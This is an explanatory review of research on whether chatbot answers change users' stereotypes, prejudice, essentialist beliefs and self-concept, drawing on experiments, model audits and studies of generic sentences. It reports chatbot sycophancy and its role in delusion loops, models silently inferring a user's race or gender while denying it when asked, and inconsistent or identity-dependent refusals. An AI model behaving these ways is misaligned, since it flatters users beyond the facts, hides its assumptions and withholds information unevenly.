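# How chatbot answers affect what users believe about themselves and about other groups

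## What does it mean for a chatbot to change a belief about oneself or a group?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People ask chatbots about other people, for example why so few men become nurses, what supporters of the other party want, or whether immigrants from some country fit in. They also ask about themselves. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have begun to study whether the answers change users' stereotypes, their feelings towards groups, or how they see their own character.

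These are different outcomes, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about another.

### Four outcomes

Before a hospital stay, a patient asks a chatbot what nurses are like. She would have guessed that six in ten nurses are caring, but after reading the answer she guesses eight in ten. Her belief about how common the trait is among nurses has changed. Psychologists call a belief that members of a social group tend to have some trait a stereotype, whether or not it is accurate, so "nurses are caring" is a stereotype even if nearly all nurses are caring.

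A father sees two girls in a coding club of twenty and asks a chatbot why there are so few. One answer could leave him thinking that girls naturally have less feeling for computers, and another that the club recruits from the boys' football team. Either way, he expects the same number of girls next year, so a survey that asked only for numbers would miss the difference in how he explains the pattern. The first explanation reflects essentialism, the belief that a group's members share a deep, fixed nature that explains their traits. The second is structural, meaning that it points to laws, institutions or circumstances. Which explanation he believes affects what he can learn later. *Thinking Structurally* points out that people with strong essentialist beliefs may reject a comparison of two groups' opportunities because they think the groups were never comparable.

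A chatbot might convince a voter that most supporters of the rival party hold milder views than he had thought, yet he might dislike them as much as before. Prejudice, a negative feeling or attitude towards a group, should therefore be measured separately from beliefs. A common measure is the feeling thermometer, a rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The remaining outcome is a change in the user's self-concept, meaning what they believe about their own traits, abilities and character. For example, a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot replies that she showed great patience, and she comes to think of herself as a patient person.

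Much of the experimental work on chatbots measures support for policies rather than any of these. For instance, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. A person can come to support that policy without liking immigrants any better or believing anything new about their traits.

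### Terms for what the chatbot writes

"Nurses are caring" is also a generic, a sentence that generalises about a kind without specifying how many members it covers. *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are. A user who reads a generic is given no figure and has to supply one. Generics may also affect beliefs about causes. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, argue that sentences like "girls wear pink" lead listeners, especially children, to see the group as a natural kind with an inborn essence.

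A hedge is wording that weakens or limits a claim, such as "may", "some studies suggest" or "it varies". Some hedges concern the evidence. Individuation hedges stress that the members of a group differ from one another ("nurses vary a great deal").

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts warrant. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) traces it to training, in which people rate sample answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings. Because raters like agreement, this process trains the model to agree.

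### How to read an experiment

Heavy users of chatbots may be younger, lonelier or more interested in politics than other people, and any of these could explain a difference in how they see immigrants or themselves. Comparing users with non-users is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots changed their beliefs. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning participants to groups by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in characteristics nobody measured, so any later difference comes from the treatment or from chance.

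In the tuition study, Chen and colleagues had some of their 5,198 participants talk with a chatbot that argued for the policy, while others watched a video on an unrelated topic. They surveyed participants' opinions immediately afterward, in December 2024, and again five weeks later. A new American president took office between the two surveys, which alone could easily have changed views on immigration. But the people who watched the video lived through the same weeks, so comparing the two groups removes any effect the news had on everyone.

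An invented example shows how to read the numbers. Two hundred people read a chatbot's answer that includes "nurses are caring", and another 200 read an answer about the weather. Everyone then estimates what percentage of nurses are caring. The average estimate is 64% in the first group and 60% in the second. Within each group, the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 20 points of the group's average.

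The raw effect is 4 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of 20 gives an effect size of 0.2, usually reported as Cohen's d, which readers can compare with the result of a study that used a seven-point scale. By convention, 0.2 is small. If 100 people from the weather group lined up from lowest estimate to highest, the average reader of the nurse answer would stand in about 58th place.

Percentage points measure a change in a share. Half of the weather group put the figure above 60, compared with about 58 per cent of the nurse group. That is a rise of 8 percentage points, or 16 per cent of the weather group's share. Headline writers do not always make clear which measure they are using.

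Any two groups would differ somewhat by chance alone. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points. It just excludes zero, so there is probably an effect, though it could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. With the same averages but only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about −4 to 12 points. A researcher would then have to report "no significant effect", which a careless reader would take to mean that there was no effect.

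### From an answer to a lasting belief

A chatbot changes a belief in ordinary life only if it gives the answer in question and the user encounters that answer, accepts it, and keeps the new belief. Political scientists have long divided persuasion in much the same way. Chen and colleagues, for example, use John Zaller's 1992 distinction between receiving a message and accepting it.

Each step from a chatbot's answer to a user's belief needs its own evidence. To learn what chatbots write, researchers ask them the same questions many times and read the answers, which differ a good deal from one group to another. Users may never ask those questions, so biased answers alone do not show that users are biased.

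Usage records and chat logs help show whether users see an answer. Participants in an experiment have little choice, but most people outside one may never start a conversation. When Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation with their chatbot, 8,253 people saw it and 73 wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. People who open a chatbot to ask for advice are different because they have already chosen to use it. Still, low exposure can greatly reduce an average effect. If only a quarter of the people in the nurse group had seen the sentence, and the rest were unaffected, the 4-point effect would fall to 1 point averaged over the group. Researchers call that average the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person saw the intended content.

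Experiments with random assignment can show acceptance, but only a later survey can show that a belief lasted, and how much of the effect remains depends on which question the survey asks. In the tuition study, support for the policy itself rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher at the follow-up, so well under half of the effect remained. On an average of three related questions, each with a five-point scale, the effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21, so more than half remained.

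### The hypothesis of 2023

In a two-page article in *Science* in June 2023, the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane gave three reasons why chatbots might be unusually likely to instill false beliefs and stereotypes. First, from early childhood, people learn more readily from speakers who seem sure and knowledgeable. Human speakers show doubt by saying "I think", pausing or correcting themselves, but the models of the time wrote fluently without such signals. Second, the more often people meet a false statement, the more firmly they believe it, even when it contradicts what they already knew, and companies were building the models into search engines and phones. Third, people ask a chatbot questions when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to influence. Once they have an answer, their curiosity drops and later evidence influences them less. If so, fixing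 a biased model does not undo its effect on people who have already asked it.

Kidd and Birhane's claim was a hypothesis, based on evidence from research on children learning from adults, repeated statements, and judges using risk scores. They reported no experiment on chatbot users and called for such studies.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested part of the hypothesis. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI-generated response and rated them again. The responses were hedged, plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). Ratings moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Hedging weakened the effect, but the model's default style was the plain one, which moved ratings most. People with weaker initial beliefs moved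 more, as the hypothesis predicts, though this may partly be arithmetic, because someone who starts at 95 can move only five points further when the AI agrees. The experiment did not focus on stereotypes, and it measured beliefs straight after each response, so it doesn't show whether the changes last.

### A loop between users and models

Kidd and Birhane also expected model output to spread over the web and become training data for future models. Later authors have extended this into a broader argument that users and models amplify each other's biases.

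In one half of the loop between people and models, people's biases influence models. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes two sources of this influence: prejudice in the text a model learns from, and the biases of the people who rate its answers.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an algorithm picks up people's bias and then whether it biases other people. Fifty people glanced at sets of faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition algorithm trained on their answers gave "sad" 65 per cent of the time, because favouring the slightly more common answer helps it to predict noisy data. New participants then judged faces and saw the algorithm's answer after each judgement.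 The judgements they made before seeing its answer rose from 50 per cent "sad" at the start to 61 per cent in the last round. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such drift. In a separate task, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments measured something close to a stereotype. Participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. They chose White men 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent. However, none of these participants talked with a chatbot, and Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the effects lasted. The feedback loop between people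 and algorithms was also not repeated, since nobody trained a second algorithm on the later participants' answers.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model mathematically how repeated exchanges with a chatbot could affect a group's beliefs. In their model, N − 1 users and one AI system estimate the same quantity. The system learns from the users' beliefs with weight λ₁, and each user takes in the system's summary with weight λ₂. Users treat the summary as independent evidence even though it already includes their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The system then learns from the inflated result, and the cycle repeats. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group grows ever surer of a wrong value; otherwise it converges on the true value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause the error. The model is idealised in that users never talk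 to one another or notice the double counting. In real chat logs, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after new GPT versions came out, although in some cases variety increased over time. A drop in variety does not show that stereotypes grew stronger, and it may have occurred because people brought different tasks.

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make the boldest claim about social bias, which is that it compounds with each generation of models. They cite a hiring experiment in which participants copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly. This supports their view that bias passes from models to users, but they don't measure whether it compounds. They also cite studies in which later models show more bias, though a change in training methods could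 produce the same result.

A faster loop could run inside a single conversation, with no retraining. A user states a belief, a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit it, and the user takes them for fresh evidence, which is the same double counting on a smaller scale. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this makes even an unbiased user more certain. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for such a loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. These were extreme cases, many from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and the order of messages cannot prove causation.

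In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found no clear evidence that the crowd's forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus moved towards those of language models after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, beyond their general movement towards the truth. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The estimated effect was 0.023, meaning that where a model's forecast lay ten points from the crowd's, the crowd moved about a quarter of a point towards it. The confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, which, as Spiro notes, is consistent with both no effect and a meaningful one. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the models whose forecasts Spiro used did not yet exist in early 2023, when the "after" measurement begins. A study would need about 500 such questions to have a decent chance of detecting an effect this small.

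## What do chatbots say when asked about groups of people?

A chatbot asked "Do immigrants hold lower-paying jobs?" might say yes, say yes with caveats, or refuse to generalise about immigrants. The philosopher Tiffany Zhu got all three kinds of answer when she gave ChatGPT-3.5 similar prompts between November 2023 and February 2024. In *How should AI talk about us?*, Zhu (2026) reports that ChatGPT hedged and refused inconsistently, even when a generalisation about a group described a well-documented social pattern. UC Irvine's notice for her talk of the same title lists the faults as "over-censorship" and the minimising of structural inequities.

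### Hedging and refusing

Zhu does not want chatbots to stop generalising. People teach and learn with generics, and some convey facts that listeners need. One of her examples is "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night". A chatbot that refuses to discuss this withholds a warning. But the sentence leaves unclear what counts as an attack, and whether the comparison is with men or with women who walk in company.

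Zhu's more surprising argument is that individuation hedges can hide discrimination. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about immigrants' jobs by saying that immigrants are diverse and work in every kind of occupation. That is true, but the user asked about a pattern, not about individuals. If employers ignore foreign qualifications or turn down applicants with foreign names, the user won't learn that from the answer. The user could conclude that there is no pattern, or that each immigrant's pay reflects only skill and effort. Zhu did not test whether users draw either conclusion.

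Zhu weighs four ways to improve the answers and finds significant trade-offs in all of them. Simple rules have clear drawbacks. A chatbot that never generalised about groups could not report a pay gap. If it generalised whenever the statistics allowed, it would say that immigrants work low-wage jobs without explaining why, and many users would assume the cause was something about immigrants themselves. Attaching the same caveat to every claim would weaken the well-supported ones as much as the doubtful ones.

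She suggests allowing generics about social groups when the chatbot also clarifies their scope, meaning how much of the group the sentence covers, and their fungibility, meaning whether members of the group are interchangeable. The second clarification would tell the user, for example, that one immigrant cannot stand in for another. She proposes an "Interdisciplinary Expert-Driven Counterfactual Dialogue" to work out what such answers should contain, and offers three strategies for putting it into practice. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) makes the related argument that models need to learn when to ask the user for more information, when to hedge and when to revise an answer. A fixed list of test questions cannot establish whether a model has learned this, because the right response depends on the conversation.

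Hedging can also do harm on questions of principle. A chatbot that hedges when asked whether women should be allowed to vote treats women's equality as an open question. OpenAI noted in its 2023 safety report on GPT-4 that some versions of the model tended to hedge on that question.

Some of the inconsistency Zhu found may come from how the prompts were worded. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group it named. ChatGPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its answers are a poor guide to what chatbots tell people today.

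### What audits of newer models have found

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, come closest to counting how often chatbots generalise about groups. They collected 376,000 questions that people had posted on Reddit forums about seven countries, and had three models answer every one. Another model then checked each answer for sentences that name a group and attribute lasting traits to it as a whole. It flagged at most about 15 per cent of any model's answers. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 71 per cent of the flags and nearly all the decisions not to flag, so the true figure is probably no higher than about 12 per cent.

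Of the three models, Mistral's Ministral generalised most and Meta's Llama least across almost every country and topic, so users' exposure to generalisations depends partly on which product they use. However, all three are small models that anyone can download, not the ones behind the most popular chatbots. Many of the questions were about relationships, careers or food and gave the models no particular reason to describe a group, so the rate could be much higher for questions like Zhu's.

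A chatbot can express a stereotype without stating it, for example by making the secretary a woman in story after story. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in about 650,000 short stories written by 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and the model made up the rest. The researchers recorded an association when a second trait was at least twice as common among characters with the specified trait as among characters in general, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom which associations reinforced a harmful stereotype.

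Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that these raters judged harmful and about 200 that they did not. All 23 models steered non-binary characters towards the arts, and 12 steered Jewish characters towards finance. In all ten languages, characters in administrative support jobs were disproportionately women. More capable models did no better than weaker ones. Yet some of the same models score almost perfectly on older bias tests, which mostly require them to choose between given answers. Claude Opus, for example, scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, one of the best known.

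Telling a model to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations it produced, but telling it to write diverse and inclusive characters did not. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages, so an audit conducted only in English would miss many of them.

It is less clear what any one user absorbs from these stories. Someone who asks for one story might get a Jewish banker, which is unremarkable on its own, and would have to read hundreds to see the pattern. The method also compares a model's stories with each other rather than with the population, so an association can be twice as common as average and still be no stronger than in real life.

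Other researchers have asked which generalisations a model will endorse. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, had twelve models rate generics from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). They compared the ratings with a formula that an earlier team had fitted to people's answers:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Here A is how acceptable the sentence is, P is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property (from 0 to 100), and C is how strongly the property distinguishes that kind from similar ones (from −3 to +3). When the property is rare, with P at 10, raising C from −1 to 2 moves A from about −2.5 to 0.7, or from rejection to mild acceptance. When P is 90, the same rise in C moves A only from 1.5 to 2.3. Under this formula, people can therefore accept a generic about a rare property, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", if the property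 is distinctive enough.

The models weighed the two factors in roughly the same way as people, though less clearly, but they treated striking properties differently. Psychologists have argued that people accept generics about dangerous things on very little evidence. The models correctly identified striking properties, but this had almost no influence on which sentences they accepted, and factual truth mattered most. If the same held for social groups, a model would be less ready than a person to conclude from a few crimes that some minority is violent. That is a guess, because the examples Abassy and colleagues give are mostly about animals, plants and objects.

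### Exaggerated differences between groups

A chatbot's description of two groups can be right about which way they differ but badly wrong about how much. Researchers have measured this mainly by having models play survey respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used profiles of real people who had answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Each profile gave the person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Two Claude models and two Llama models then answered the survey questions as if they were that person.

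Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among the real people, but between 60 and 69 per cent among the simulated people. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the real variation and up to 67 per cent of the simulated variation.

These percentages are the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. If two equally large groups average 2.6 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2, membership explains 10 per cent of the total variation. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.3 instead, membership explains 64 per cent, although the averages are the same. So a rise from 10 to 64 per cent can mean that the groups differ more, that members of the same group differ less, or both.

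The models exaggerated the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared the share of each group at the high end of the scale and found gaps between groups two to four times as wide as in reality. Too little variety within groups probably also widened these gaps, and an earlier study of ordinary prose supports this. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) had ChatGPT write texts about people of different backgrounds, and the texts about lower-status groups resembled one another more than those about higher-status groups.

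The gender-role and bank figures are among the most extreme. Across all the American questions, the typical exaggeration was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the form of the prompt. The models still exaggerated on most questions, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest.

The benchmark cannot show whether ordinary chatbot answers exaggerate as much as simulated respondents do. There, a model answered as one imaginary person by returning one option or a set of probabilities, whereas a user who asks what conservatives think about working mothers gets several paragraphs, perhaps with a poll result and a caveat.

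Asking a model to predict what a group's members would say is closer to what a real user would ask. When a person makes such a prediction, it is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what the group's members believe. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Some participants wrote down what the pictures brought to mind. Others predicted what a member of a group, for example a Republican or a Democrat, would write. Using only the words, GPT-4o mini then guessed which of two groups they belonged to. Random guessing would be right half the time.

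| Share of responses sorted correctly (%) | Party | Gender | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own associations | 49 | 54 | 60 | 51 | 52 |
| People's predictions for each group | 65 | 75 | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini's predictions | 90 | 85 | 99.9 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama's predictions | 79 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 86 |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in an inkblot. People expected the two groups' answers to differ somewhat, but the models predicted such different answers that a classifier could nearly always tell which party a prediction was for. Scores were also higher for both models than for people in every comparison when the classifier was Llama instead of GPT-4o mini, which might be unusually good at recognising its own stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues call the result "stereotype hallucination" because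 the differences the models predicted were not exaggerations of the small differences found among people. Further training on participants' real answers did not fix the problem.

Both models are small and already old. Inkblots are also an extreme test, because nobody has polled Democrats on them, so a model can rely only on its general associations with the word "Democrat". For questions about tax or abortion, it can draw on decades of surveys.

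### Answers that depend on who is asking

Sometimes the group is the user's own. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave six models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day, and in some prompts told them that the user was autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 15.5 per cent of the time without that information and 74.4 per cent of the time with it. On average across the six models, mentioning autism made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely. Models also leaned towards advising users to stay home from dates, stick to familiar choices and avoid confrontation.

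Wohn and colleagues tested whether stereotypes were responsible by using prompts in which users described themselves as, for example, introverted or extroverted. If a model treated autistic users as introverts, saying "I'm autistic" and saying "I'm introverted" should have changed its advice in the same scenarios. The changes matched only partly, with average correlations between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. Dilemmas about honesty or low intelligence showed almost no effect. It is also unclear whether the cautious advice was wrong. Of 11 autistic adults who looked at examples, some found it supportive and others infantilising. One said, "It takes a statistic and smears it across everybody."

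Those users had told the model about themselves, but a model can also infer a user's group from cues in the conversation and change its answers to match, which is called implicit personalisation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this with 14,000 scripted conversations and three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The scripts covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or social class. A simulated user said hello, with or without stating a group, and then asked for advice six times. The requests mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things that research has linked to a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men.

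Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for the models' guesses about a user's group both inside the models and in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the numbers a model computes while processing text. They also asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and indirect ones that asked for something that depended on the user's group, such as a story about the user at a festival from their own culture.

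When users did not state their race but repeatedly mentioned stereotypically Asian things, the probe returned "Asian" in 98.8 per cent of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time, so a user who suspected the chatbot of making assumptions would have been wrongly reassured by asking. But Llama's festival story included Korean street food and K-pop.

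It helped when users stated their group, but not always enough. When users gave their gender and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama's internal state up to 38.6 per cent of the time. In Gemma, the stereotyped gender also appeared in the text of an extra 8 to 26 per cent of answers to indirect questions.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adding the probe's weights to their internal numbers, which pushes a model towards a chosen group. This worked well for users who had stated a group. When users had not stated one, the researchers pushed the models towards "no information", but answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

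The scripts raise six stereotyped topics in a row, which few real users would do, and most of the stereotypes are American. A probe can also detect information that never affects what the model writes. And an answer can name a group without giving worse advice, although Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that users a model classified as men got longer and more detailed answers than those it classified as women.

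Chatbots may stereotype people based only on how they write. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compared responses to text in African American English and in Standard American English. Claude Haiku assigned writers of African American English the job of janitor 14 times and software engineer once. It assigned writers of Standard American English the job of janitor 8 times and software engineer 7 times. These numbers are very small, and the prompts asked the model to assign the writer a job, which ordinary users seldom do.

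Whether a chatbot answers at all can depend on who the user appears to be. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies followed by requests for censored or illegal information. It refused more often when the biography described someone younger, female or Asian American. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions that the user would probably dislike. Most audits include no user history with their questions, so they cannot detect differences like these.

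## How do people understand generalising and hedged sentences?

Generics leave out how many members of a group have a trait and why. Psychologists have studied how readers fill in this information, mostly using sentences about invented animals and peoples so that participants cannot rely on what they already know.

### How many members does a generic cover?

Much of this research goes back to experiments that the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman published in 2010. They gave some participants a generic about an invented animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and asked what percentage of lorches had them. They told other participants that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of lorches had purple feathers, then asked whether the generic was true.

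People who read the generic sentence "Lorches have purple feathers" guessed, on average, that about 96 per cent of lorches have them. But when people were told the percentage and asked whether the generic was true, the percentages at which they accepted it averaged only about 69, according to *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a critical review by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues. For sentences with "most", the two averages were almost equal, at 78 and 77. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman concluded that people accept generics on weak evidence and then draw strong conclusions from them. If so, a stereotype can grow as it passes from one person to the next. A speaker who knows that half of lorches have purple feathers thinks the generic is true and says it, and the listener then believes that nearly all of them do.

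The figure of 69 is the average of all the percentages at which people answered "true", not the lowest percentage they would accept. Someone who accepts the generic at all five levels scores 50, and someone who accepts it only from 50 per cent upwards scores 70. An average of 69 therefore fits people who, on the whole, accepted the generic once about half of the lorches had purple feathers.

*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) compared generics about invented animals with generics about invented groups of people in four experiments with 665 participants. The gap between accepting a generic and drawing conclusions from it was about the same size for both. A difference was plausible because readers may expect the members of a human group to vary more than the members of a species, in which case a generic about the group should suggest a lower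 percentage.

One explanation, which Cella and colleagues take from the cognitive scientists Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman, is that a generic means "more than some threshold", and the listener has to guess the threshold. "Most" has a fixed threshold of one half. For a generic, suppose that every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that a share p of the members is above the threshold is then simply p, so the listener should weight each possible share by its size:

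belief in p after the generic ∝ p × belief in p before it

How much a generalising sentence changes a listener's estimate depends heavily on what the listener believed beforehand, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a listener thinks that a feather colour is equally likely to occur in 95 per cent of a species or in 5 per cent. After the listener hears "lorches have purple feathers", the odds are 95 to 5 in favour of the higher figure, and the listener's average estimate rises from 50 to about 90 per cent. Now suppose the trait is patience, and the listener thinks that 30, 50 or 70 per cent of any nation's people are patient, each equally likely. After the listener hears that the people of some nation are patient, the average estimate for that nation rises only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

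If the model is right, a single generic should change a user's beliefs about women or immigrants, whom the user has met, much less than beliefs about the invented lorches. The equal gaps that Cella and colleagues found are hard to explain with the model if readers do expect human groups to be more varied. But their groups were invented too, so the results do not show how people read generics about groups they know.

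Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman also found that people accept generics about dangerous traits more readily than generics about other traits, at least for invented animals. Later evidence, which Neufeld and colleagues review, is mixed. In a 2017 experiment, danger made people readier to accept generics about animals and objects but not about groups of people. In a 2019 experiment, children and adults learned that invented creatures called glippets love to play with either toys or fire. They were less willing to assume that the next glippet would love fire than that it would love toys. People may still avoid a group after reading that it is dangerous, without overestimating how many of its members are dangerous. For example, people stay out of water with sharks in it even when they know that attacks are rare, because an attack would be so bad.

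The strongest challenge is to the claim that only generics show this gap. In *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal argue that the scoring method used in 2010 could hide a gap for "most". A sentence about "most lorches" is strictly true just above 50 per cent, but someone who answers "true" at 70 and 90 gets the average, 80, as their score, which is close to what people infer from the word. Reuter and colleagues instead asked one group for the minimum percentage that would make each sentence true and another group what percentage the sentence implied. They recruited 150 people and kept the 114 who gave 100 per cent for "all". For "most", "some", "usually" and "typically", the implied percentage was about 10 points above the minimum. For generics, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. In a second experiment,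 with traits like "deadly red feathers", the gap was significant for every type of sentence, including generics.

Generics may still be a problem despite these results. Each participant judged all six types of sentence, and seeing a generic alongside "some" and "most" may have led people to read it as nearly "all" in both tasks. The generics also implied substantially higher percentages than "most", "usually" or "typically" did. So a chatbot that wrote "most nurses are caring" instead of "nurses are caring" would probably lead users to a lower estimate of how many nurses are caring, but they could still infer more than the evidence supports.

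How much this matters depends on which sentence a speaker chooses. Someone who knows that 52 per cent of lorches have blue feathers may agree that "most lorches have blue feathers" is true but still prefer to say "about half". Neufeld and colleagues describe later experiments in which cooperative speakers generally chose sentences that would give listeners roughly the right figure, while speakers whose goals conflicted with their listeners' chose misleading ones.

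Chatbots may not choose between generic and hedged sentences the way people do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and two chatbots how best to report a medium-sized effect from a medical study. Only 6 per cent of people chose the plain generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose it 52 per cent of the time, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to people and mostly chose "this study suggests".

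### Do generics make people believe in a group's essence?

Even a reader who correctly estimates how many members of a group have a trait may be wrong about why they have it. In 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested whether generics encourage essentialism, using a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. Adults and children aged three and four read one of three versions. The first used generics, such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees". The other two described individuals, either with the group's name ("This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees") or without it ("This one sleeps in tall trees"). The researchers then asked questions such as whether a Zarpie adopted by a mother from another group would turn out like its birth mother or its adoptive mother. Someone with essentialist beliefs should choose the birth mother.

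Both adults and children gave more essentialist answers after reading the generics. In a further study, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek led parents to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms and listened to them talk with their children. These parents used more than twice as many generics about Zarpies. Parents could therefore pass essentialism on to their children through generics, and several researchers have advised adults to use fewer generics about social groups, especially around children.

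The philosopher Jennifer Saul objected that the comparison was unfair. "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees" is about one individual, so the experiment could not show whether the generic form matters or whether any sentence about a large part of the group would have the same effect. Even a story about one man can suggest something about his whole ethnic group if the speaker has no other reason to mention his ethnicity. Saul then worked with the psychologist Elena Hoicka, who led a study comparing generics with sentences that used words like "many" and "most". After both types of sentence, children and adults expected a new Zarpie to sleep in tall trees. Neither type made them more essentialist about where the habit came from.

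Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil found a reason why such experiments might disagree. They asked separately whether people see a group as a kind, whose members have a lot in common, and whether they think it has an essence. To test the first, they asked questions such as whether a fact about one "Vawn" was probably true of other Vawns. To test the second, they asked, for example, whether something internal or microscopic causes Vawns' behaviour, and whether a Vawn could ever stop being one. Generics had a large effect on the answers about kinds but only a small effect on the answers about essences. Generics encouraged belief in an essence when the trait was biological, as in "men grow beards", but not when it was social or neutral.

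Noyes and Keil's results are less conclusive than they might appear, because researchers disagree about what counts as essentialism. In one of their questions about kinds, Noyes and Keil asked whether all Vawns are basically the same underneath their superficial differences. Other psychologists would call a yes answer essentialist, and by their definition the same data would show a stronger effect.

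Nadya Vasilyeva, Alison Gopnik and Tania Lombrozo asked whether people could understand a generic structurally. "Girls play with dolls" might be true because of something in girls, or because toy shops fill the girls' section with dolls. In a 2018 experiment, they told five- and six-year-olds and adults that the children of some group played an invented ball game. The surrounding story suggested that either something about the children or their circumstances explained this. Participants of both ages readily gave structural explanations when the story suggested them. Without such cues, most participants explained the pattern by something in the children, though adults did so less than the younger participants. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo later got similar results from adults who read about an invented group of immigrants. In a study of three- to eight-year-olds, structural cues also made essentialist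 expectations less common.

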